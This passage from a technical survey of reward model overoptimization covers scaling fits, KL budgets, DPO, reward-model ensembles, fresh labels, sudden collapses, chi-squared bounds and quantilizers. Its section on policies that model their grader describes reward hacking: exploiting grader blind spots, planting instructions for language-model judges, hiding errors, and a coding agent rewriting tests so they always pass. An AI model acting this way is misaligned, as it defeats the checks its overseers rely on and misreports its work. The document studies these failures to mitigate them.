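| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
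| 4 billion | exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy had an $R^2$ of 0.989 for $\sqrt{\log M}$ under both methods.

The peaks clearly grew more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, the data can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range, so $\log M$ would have had an $R^2$ of about 0.998 even if the peaks had followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ perfectly. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$, though not as closely as it fit the smallest proxy.

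The researchers made the labels noisy by drawing each winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. This lowered the $R^2$ of $\sqrt{\log M}$ to between 0.947 and 0.963. The same upper limit holds with noisy labels, and Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noise would average out with more comparisons, but their proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how many. When the noise scale equals $\sigma$, the proof's bound on the loss from noise falls below $\sigma$ only at about $10^{70}$ comparisons, though the real loss is surely much smaller than the bound.

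The fit supports the formula more than the derivation. Because $a$ and $b$ are free parameters, the fit tests the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

More importantly, each training response appeared in only one pair. In the model, every winner would then have the same posterior mean, so the gain could never exceed $0.56\sigma$, however many pairs the developer collected. The test responses were also new, and the model predicts no gain from choosing among responses that nobody has compared. The peaks kept rising anyway, presumably because a network generalizes from one response to similar ones, which the model rules out by assuming independent rewards. One can instead treat each "response" in the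 model as a type of answer that recurs across prompts. Aouad and colleagues similarly describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize, but they don't estimate it.

### Choosing a KL budget

According to the theory, $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats. For best-of-$n$, where KL is about $\log n - 1$, the number of draws should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

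A developer needs to know $p$ to turn this into a budget. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 13.3 nats if $p$ = 1 but only 4.1 nats if $p$ = 0.0001. By Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ formula, a developer who used 13.3 nats when gold reward peaked at 4.1 would lose almost two-thirds of the peak gain. Even when $p$ = 1, the budget would be 13.3 nats based on the upper limit but 6.7 based on the construction that compares every pair.

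The experiment offers some evidence about $p$. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of about 8 nats. If $p$ were 1 and the proxies used their data as well as the upper limit allows, the peaks would have stopped rising at about 1,500 comparisons, because this KL budget would have become the binding limit. They kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either $p$ was below about 0.005 or the proxies fell well short of that upper limit.

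The advice is about the KL at which the peak occurs, but the fits describe only the peak's height. The two are hard to reconcile in the best-of-$n$ formula. If the height grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$ and the KL at the peak grows like $\log M$, then $\alpha$, the initial gain per unit of distance, must be the same for every $M$. But $\alpha$ depends on how well the proxy correlates with gold reward on ordinary responses, which should improve with more data. A $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve also has no threshold like the one Gao and colleagues found at about 2,000 comparisons.

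### Policy training, human labels and adaptive data

Best-of-$n$ and reweighting both choose among responses generated by the base policy. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy, and training can require much more KL for the same gain in reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest possible reward at each KL for a summarization task and a safety task, using 10,000 responses per prompt. Best-of-$n$ came close to this maximum at every KL. PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed far below it even with the best settings from an extensive search. If much of a policy's KL doesn't increase its reward, stopping at $\log(pM)$ nats would end training too early.

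Human labels may also behave differently from the simulated ones. The theorem assumes that the noise is independent across comparisons, so it does not cover biases that most labelers share.

The theorem also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. Choosing them as results come in can achieve much more with the same number of comparisons. With exact labels, a knockout tournament of 300,000 comparisons finds the best of 300,001 responses, which is worth about $4.6\sigma$ when $p$ = 1. With the same number of comparisons, a design fixed in advance that compares every pair finds only the best of 774, worth about $3.2\sigma$, and it would need 45 billion comparisons to match the tournament. Choosing pairs as results come in doesn't change the upper limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses.

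Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used adaptive collection to train a 9-billion-parameter language model. For each prompt, their method samples 16 responses and requests a comparison of the pair whose outcome is most uncertain according to an ensemble of 100 small networks. A larger reward model supplied the labels. With fewer than 20,000 of them, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. It also updated the policy and the proxy after every batch, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers project that a million labels collected this way would match a billion ordinary ones, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 they tested.

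## Do the curves persist with other training methods, ensembles and fresh labels?

Gao and colleagues measured their curves with one family of models, and used the same gold reward model to label the training data and to measure true reward. Later experiments changed the training method, the proxy or the way true reward was measured. The most informative ones measure it with a source unlikely to share the proxy's mistakes, such as human judgments, software tests or a simulator.

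### People as judges

Stiennon and colleagues had found the same rise and fall two years earlier with human judges. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones more often at first, then less often, even though the reward model kept predicting improvement.

They also ran best-of-$n$ with up to 2,048 draws, or about 6.6 nats, and included ROUGE as a proxy. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of their reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback, but only about 50%, or chance, on summaries from their optimized model.

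Human judgment is a better standard than a gold model, but in this experiment it isn't fully independent of the proxy. Hired labelers provided the training comparisons and also judged the results. If labelers overvalue some feature, the proxy learns to reward it, and the curve overstates the quality of results that have it.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

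$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then

$$\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

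Training adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The policy therefore contains its own proxy reward, and training never samples new responses to find high scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that this doesn't prevent overoptimization. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. They ran each method at seven KL penalty weights and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak penalty usually peaked within the first quarter of the data, so the fall can't come from training on the same comparisons repeatedly.

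Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d = \sqrt{KL}$, which is the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

The position of the peak depended on model size. The smallest policy started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected the peak's position. The two results are compatible because in direct alignment a larger policy is also a larger proxy reward model. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but didn't remove the fall, and may have made it worse.

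Among DPO and SLiC models, the implicit reward's accuracy in classifying preferences had little or no relationship to the policy's win rate. IPO models showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models were better at both. Other kinds of reward model show a similar mismatch. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that reward models do better in validation when they write out their reasoning before scoring than when they only give an answer, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once developers optimize a policy against these reward models.

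### Software tests as the true reward

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on short Python problems and measured true reward by running tests, whose results don't depend on a reward model's predictions. They fitted the proxy, a linear regression on surface features of the code, to the test results of 1,600 programs and then kept it fixed. Over 400 steps of GRPO, the proxy reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615, while the test reward peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. By the end, the policy's programs were about 17 tokens long, at a KL of only 1.35 nats.

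The size of that fall is partly misleading. Reddy and Karmakar also trained a policy directly on the test results, and its reward fell from a high of 0.687 to 0.460 even though it had no proxy to overoptimize. Each high is the best of many short, noisy stretches of training, so it overstates what the policy could reliably do. Comparing final scores is safer, and the policy trained on the proxy still ended far lower, at 0.063 against 0.460. But the proxy was deliberately crude and the comparison covers one random seed, so the experiment is best taken as an illustration.

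Their best-of-$n$ experiments produced three different curves:

- In a tiny programming language with six commands, a simple proxy raised true reward from 0.079 to a peak near $n$ = 512. By $n$ = 2,048 it was back down to 0.104.
- In a richer language with about 10 billion possible programs, a simple proxy led to a plateau. True reward was 0.191 at $n$ = 256 and 0.184 at $n$ = 4,096, a difference small enough to be chance.
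- A stronger proxy in the richer language raised true reward from 0.056 to 0.357, and it was still rising at $n$ = 4,096.

Agreement weakened even with the stronger proxy. At low pressure, the programs it selected earned 94% of the true reward possible with perfect selection from the same programs, but at $n$ = 4,096 this fell to 59%. This is the milder of the two failures, in which more selection still increases the true reward but achieves a shrinking share of the available gain.

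Language models that judged code without running it showed a similar loss. The weaker of two judges got 84% of the achievable reward when choosing from 2 programs and 73% when choosing from 32. The stronger judge's share fell from 86% to 82%, which was not statistically significant. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' general claim that the eventual decline of true reward under too much training is "a structural guarantee". True reward that plateaus or is still rising at $n$ = 4,096 could still fall later, but the fall may require more optimization pressure than any developer would use.

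True reward may also never rise. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which probably cut off the answer line at the end. An initial improvement was unlikely because the proxy ignored correctness and the model began at chance.

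The size of the drop in this experiment also depends heavily on the score for a missing answer. Sahoo and Shenk define true reward as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The accuracy and answer rate imply that true reward on this scale fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones.

### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average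 minus a multiple of the variance.

In best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but plain averaging did when labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, gold reward fell less with the cautious rules, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the fall. With a single proxy, removing it required a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gain.

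Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors, so ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked better. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest proxies, mixed ensembles beat the base policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

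The zero point of each reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the lowest of an ensemble's five scores might just come from a model whose scores all run low. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

No way of combining scores removes errors that all members share. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The average of $m$ members then has an error variance of

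$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}.$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5. The cautious rules have the same weakness, because if every member overrates a response by the same amount, the lowest score is too high and there is no disagreement to penalize.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the proxy rewarded factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The bias toward lists would be hard to detect in held-out comparisons, because lists were equally rare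 among preferred and rejected responses.

The choice of judge may explain part of the difference between the two studies. If Coste and colleagues' gold model had overvalued lists, lists would have counted as an improvement in their experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and a general language model not trained on them. They found more overoptimization with the general model as judge. This suggests that a judge trained on the same data as the proxy underestimates overoptimization.

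### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's responses and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for how much this would help. In their formula for reinforcement learning, moving a distance $d$ raises gold reward by $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Suppose that training covers the distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

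$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The new labels therefore add $\beta d \log k$. With the earlier made-up values of $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.2, a single round peaks at 20 nats. Covering the same distance in more rounds gives these gains:

| Rounds | KL within each round | Total gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
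| 1 | 20 nats | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5.0 nats | 1.52 |
| 3 | 2.2 nats | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.3 nats | 2.14 |
| 16 | 0.08 nats | 3.38 |

With $k$ rounds, the peak is also $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, because each round can go as far as its own peak.

The problem with the prediction, shown in the last row of the table, is that splitting the same distance into more and more rounds would bring unlimited gain. This happens because the formula's slope is infinite at the start of each round, where the formula is least reliable. Assuming constant $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is also optimistic, since the easiest improvements probably come in the first round.

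In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, repeating most experiments with eight random seeds. In each round, they collected labels for responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. In the first round, gold reward fell below the base policy's level after about 200 nats of KL. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL when they restarted from the base policy each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization always remained.

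Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it had four times as much data, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra data. A proxy trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse, which is better evidence that labeling the current policy's responses helps.

Fresh labels didn't fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become less varied, so a better proxy had fewer alternatives to select from.

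These results support using fresh labels but don't really test the predicted extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. The plateau after three rounds is not strong evidence against the formula, which predicts that, at a fixed distance, three rounds bring 79% of the extra gain from four. The formula also requires the distances from each round to add up, which they don't if the policy restarts every round. They do if it continues, but Wolf and colleagues let each round run well past its peak. A proper test would stop each round early and check whether $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same.

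The source of the labels matters too. In another run, Reddy and Karmakar updated their crude proxy every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of the policy's recent programs. The final true reward was 0.397, compared with 0.063 for the fixed proxy. When a language model estimated the test results, the final true reward was 0.288. It is less clear which programs to label. Labeling the programs that the proxy selected was about ten times as efficient as labeling random ones in their small artificial languages, but this advantage disappeared on real Python code.

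Stiennon and colleagues used fresh labels to train the final version of their reward model, from about 12,000 comparisons involving summaries by policies trained against the previous version. Their human-judged curve for reinforcement learning covers only that previous version, so it doesn't show how far the new labels moved the peak.

### Sudden collapses

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated tasks whose true reward they knew exactly. They trained policies of very different sizes on each proxy. With five of the proxies, larger policies got more proxy reward and less true reward, and with four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some size. Proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most of the nine settings.

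In one task, the policy controlled a self-driving car merging onto a highway. The true reward penalized long average commutes, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies merged, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Its passengers were stuck, but average speed stayed high because most of the cars were on the highway and kept moving fast. A developer who tested only the smaller policies would not have seen this failure.

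In an Atari game, the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Varying the policy's size revealed no harm from this, but with longer training, true reward rose at first and then declined. A proxy that looks safe under one kind of optimization pressure can therefore fail under another.

The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective shows how a collapse can happen without warning. Suppose an exploit has a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the base policy, and its proxy reward is one point higher than that of every other response. Its odds under the optimized policy are about $10^{-20}e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. At $\beta$ = 0.05, the policy still produces it only about five times in a trillion. As $\beta$ falls from 0.024 to 0.020, its probability rises from 1% to 99%. For an exploit with a base probability of one in a million, the same rise is more gradual,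 occurring as $\beta$ falls from 0.11 to 0.054.

This switch looks gradual when plotted against KL, which is 0.4 nats when the exploit's probability is 1% and about 46 nats when it is 99%. The same failure can therefore look like a smooth decline on one axis and an abrupt drop on another. Averaging over prompts can also hide abrupt changes, as it did with the changes of answer to Gao and colleagues' riddle.

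Extrapolating a smooth curve is reasonable when more optimization pressure only changes how often behaviors already in the data occur. This was probably the case when Gao and colleagues correctly predicted best-of-60,000 results from best-of-1,000 results. Extrapolation will miss a behavior that only a larger policy can carry out, or one too rare to have appeared in any sample. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough, and propose comparing new policies' behavior with that of a trusted policy.

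### Policies that model their grader

Gao and colleagues' curves don't cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy. Wang and colleagues describe a stage at which the policy treats its grader as something it can exploit, through behaviors such as finding the grader's blind spots, inserting instructions aimed at a language model judge, complying selectively and hiding errors. These behaviors require different amounts of understanding. Ordinary training already finds blind spots, and the policy that learned to write 17-token programs did not need to understand what a grader is.

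A reward-seeking policy predicts what its grader will reward and chooses its responses accordingly. This might make overoptimization start earlier, because the policy could work out an exploit instead of finding it by chance. If the policy behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring true reward, the usual curves would still show the loss of true reward. They would miss it if the policy behaved well only on the responses that people check, or interfered with the measurement. Reward-seeking could lead to this kind of manipulation, which the earlier curves left out, but does not necessarily involve it.

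Reddy and Karmakar tried to produce such manipulation by asking a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write subtly wrong programs that a judge would accept, but most of the programs were correct. When the model could see the judge's score and revise its program four times, both the score and the true reward fell. Picking the most overrated of 32 honest programs produced an average error of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. At this level of ability, selection misled the judge far more than persuasion did. But because the model mostly failed to write deceptive programs, the experiment can't show that the judge would have resisted them.

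Exact tests are no protection if the policy can change them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that rewrites its tests so that they always pass. Reddy and Karmakar found misleading programs, but none that had interfered with the testing software, though they expect more capable models to try.

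## What does agreement on familiar behavior guarantee after a limited departure from it?

A validation test covers only behavior like the base policy's, but we can still use its result to bound how far true reward falls if optimization moves the policy only a limited distance from the base policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove such a bound in *Correlated Proxies*. It depends on how much the proxy reward has risen, how well proxy and true reward correlate on the base policy's behavior, and how far the new policy has moved.

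### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition of reward hacking should exclude proxies that were never reasonable. Optimizing the negative of the true reward makes things worse, for example, but nobody would call it reward hacking. A definition also needs a threshold for how bad a result must be, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily due to hacking.

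A proxy reward is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the same base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens to a policy that maximizes it.

This definition is much less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies. In the three-action example with a uniform base policy, the proxy optimum has a true return of −1, compared with 0 for the base policy, so the proxy is hackable under this definition. If the mirrored reward is the true one, the proxy optimum has a true return of 4.16 and the proxy isn't hackable. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable in both cases.

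The threshold can be lenient. In Gans's example, best-of-10 sampling is past the peak in true reward, but its average of 0.808 is still above the base policy's 0.743, so it doesn't count as hacking. A worse base policy would lower the threshold further.

A learned reward meets the correlation condition if it is accurate on the base policy's behavior. If its mean squared error there is at most $\varepsilon$ times the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. But some harmless errors also lower the correlation. For example, a reward model might score every answer to one prompt 10 points too high. This doesn't change any comparison between policies, but it lowers the correlation across prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards avoids this problem.

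### The bound

For this result, multiply returns and occupancy measures by $1-\gamma$, so that occupancies sum to 1 and a return is an average reward. Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy $\pi_0$. For any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the base policy never does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J_0(\pi) - J_0(\pi_0)}{\sigma_0} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_1(\pi) - J_1(\pi_0)}{\sigma_1} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

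The left side is the gain in true return, in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the gain in proxy return, also in standard deviations. The second is a penalty that grows as the correlation weakens and as the policy moves away from the base policy. The distance is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\eta^\pi(s,a)^2}{\eta^{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1.$$

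It is zero if the occupancy measures are identical and infinite if $\pi$ does something that the base policy never does.

The proof rescales the two rewards to $Z_0$ and $Z_1$, which have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy $\pi_0$. The difference $Z_1 - rZ_0$ has variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under $\pi_0$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The average of $Z_1 - rZ_0$ under $\pi$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

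Despite the factor $1/r$, the maximum guaranteed gain in true return is smaller for weakly correlated proxies. The gain in proxy return can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so the guaranteed gain in true return is at most $(1 - \sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This multiplier is 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.27 at 0.5.

In the three-action example, where the correlation under the uniform policy is 0.64, the bound gives these results in standard deviations:

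| Policy | Gain in proxy return | $\chi^2$ | Lower bound on change in true return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First boundary | 0.71 | 0.51 | +0.26 | +0.45 |
| Proxy optimum | 0.84 | 2.00 | −0.39 | −0.34 |

The bound guarantees an improvement at the first boundary, but at the proxy optimum it allows a loss slightly larger than the actual loss. A developer who maximized the bound instead of the proxy would choose the three actions with probabilities 0.54, 0.46 and 0. The true return would be 1.28, close to the 1.33 at the boundary.

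The bound also works where treating the correlation as an angle failed. When the base policy takes action 1 only once in 1,000 times, the correlation is 0.9985, but a policy that always takes action 1 has a $\chi^2$ of 999. The bound then allows a loss of 0.43 standard deviations, which matches the actual loss to two decimal places.

The bound covers every kind of error, so it underestimates the gain when errors are harmless. For best-of-$n$ with no tied scores, $\chi^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.8, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.45 standard deviations when $n = 5$ and disappears at $n = 22$. If the proxy's error is independent normal noise, the actual gain is 0.93 standard deviations at $n = 5$ and keeps rising with $n$. To guarantee any gain at $n = 1{,}000$, the correlation would have to exceed 0.989.

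### Why χ² penalizes rare behavior more than KL

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's and the base policy's probabilities, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If a policy always does something that the base policy did once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats, but $\chi^2$ is about a million. A limit on KL may not bound the average of a heavy-tailed proxy at all, but a limit on $\chi^2$ bounds the average of any reward with finite variance.

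The two penalties also lead to different policies. For a single prompt, a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the probability of response $y$ by a factor proportional to $e^{R_1(y)/\beta}$, where $R_1(y)$ is its proxy reward. Now replace KL with $\chi^2/2$, which is nearly the same for small changes. The factor becomes

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{R_1(y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factor now grows linearly with proxy reward instead of exponentially. Suppose an exploit's proxy reward is half a point above average and $\beta$ = 0.02. The $\chi^2$ penalty lets it become at most 26 times as likely, while the KL penalty could let it become up to 72 billion times as likely. An exploit with a base probability of one in a billion would stay negligible under the first penalty but could take over under the second.

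### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Penalties in language-model training usually compare the probabilities of actions. In longer tasks, a small change in these probabilities can greatly change which states the policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy for simulated insulin dosing that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

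Their proof uses a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the bad one. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.99 and that the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step. The agent's discounted time in these two states is then split equally between them. Raising the probability of leaving to 2% raises the bad state's share to two-thirds, even though the KL divergence between the action probabilities in the good state is only 0.004 nats. The true reward favors the good state and the proxy favors the bad one, but the two rewards agree in the other states, which the policy can't affect. If the agent spends 95% of its time in those other states under the base policy, the overall correlation between the rewards is 0.9.

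They use examples of this kind to prove that no standard penalty on action probabilities, including KL and $\chi^2$, guarantees an improvement in every environment. For each penalty, some environment has a policy that does better on the penalized objective but has a lower true return. They choose the environment after the penalty, so a penalty tuned to a particular environment may still work there.

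For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The KL divergences are also equal, up to a constant factor, when each token counts as a separate action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold longer conversations.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. This network's output estimates the log ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures, and the training algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this ratio from the proxy reward.

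They tested the method in five environments. The traffic task is the highway merge that Pan and colleagues used. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political cost. In the insulin task, the proxy rewards cheap treatment over the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The language-model task uses a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model.

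The table gives the median true reward (gold reward for the language model) over five random seeds, using the best penalty weight in each case. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
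| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every policy ended far below its base policy in true reward when trained without a penalty, but above it when trained with the $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy. Training with the penalty achieved about 85% of the gain from training directly on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

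The evidence for penalizing occupancy is stronger than the evidence for $\chi^2$. In the insulin task, a KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well (−48.9), while a $\chi^2$ penalty on actions did no better than the base policy. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24.

To get these results, the researchers also used the true reward to choose the penalty weights, which a developer couldn't do. The theory recommends a weight of $\sigma_1\sqrt{1-r^2}$ on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a weight of $\sigma_1$ should be safe for any positive correlation. In the insulin task, however, that weight gave a true reward of −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6, probably because the second network only estimates the divergence and training doesn't find the exact optimum. Even exact optimization may not guarantee a gain. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw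 and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

In the language-model task, $\chi^2$ was easier to tune than KL. With $\chi^2$, five of the nine weights gave a higher gold reward than the base policy, compared with two for KL. At the best weights, a separate language model preferred the $\chi^2$ policy's answers to the base policy's 52.8% of the time in the median run, compared with 51.5% for KL. Both improvements are small. However, one of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%, while all the $\chi^2$ runs stayed above 51.9%.

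Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave about the same gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL. The new result is consistent with this, because the comparison was between penalized runs and a fully trained unpenalized run that was long past its peak. An early-stopped run might have scored about as well as the penalized ones. The bound also covers such a run, since it depends only on the final policy, not on how it was trained.

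These guarantees are all relative to the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tried the same kinds of penalty in four of these environments with weaker base policies, and found that no penalty worked well enough. It got better results by collecting preferences between runs of the base policy and runs of the optimized policy, then using those preferences to correct the proxy.

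### Quantilizers

Another way to limit the departure from the base policy is to limit how much more likely any response can become. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the base policy's responses by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top share $q$, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, then,

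$$\text{average cost under the quantilizer} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{average cost under the base policy}.$$

When a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 uses the made-up proxy that scores one response in a million wrongly, one in 10,000 of its responses is flawed. Its average true reward is 0.995, whereas full optimization brings the average to 0.

This bound requires no correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The developer does have to know that the base policy's average cost is low enough to stay acceptable when multiplied by $1/q$. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million runs, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.001 may cause one once in a thousand runs. The bound also doesn't guarantee improvement, because with a useless proxy the quantilizer does no better than the base policy.

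In long tasks, the guarantee depends on whether the quantilizer ranks whole runs or single actions. If it picks from the top half of runs, no run becomes more than twice as likely as under the familiar behavior. If it picks from the top half of actions at each of 100 steps, some runs could become $2^{100}$ times as likely.

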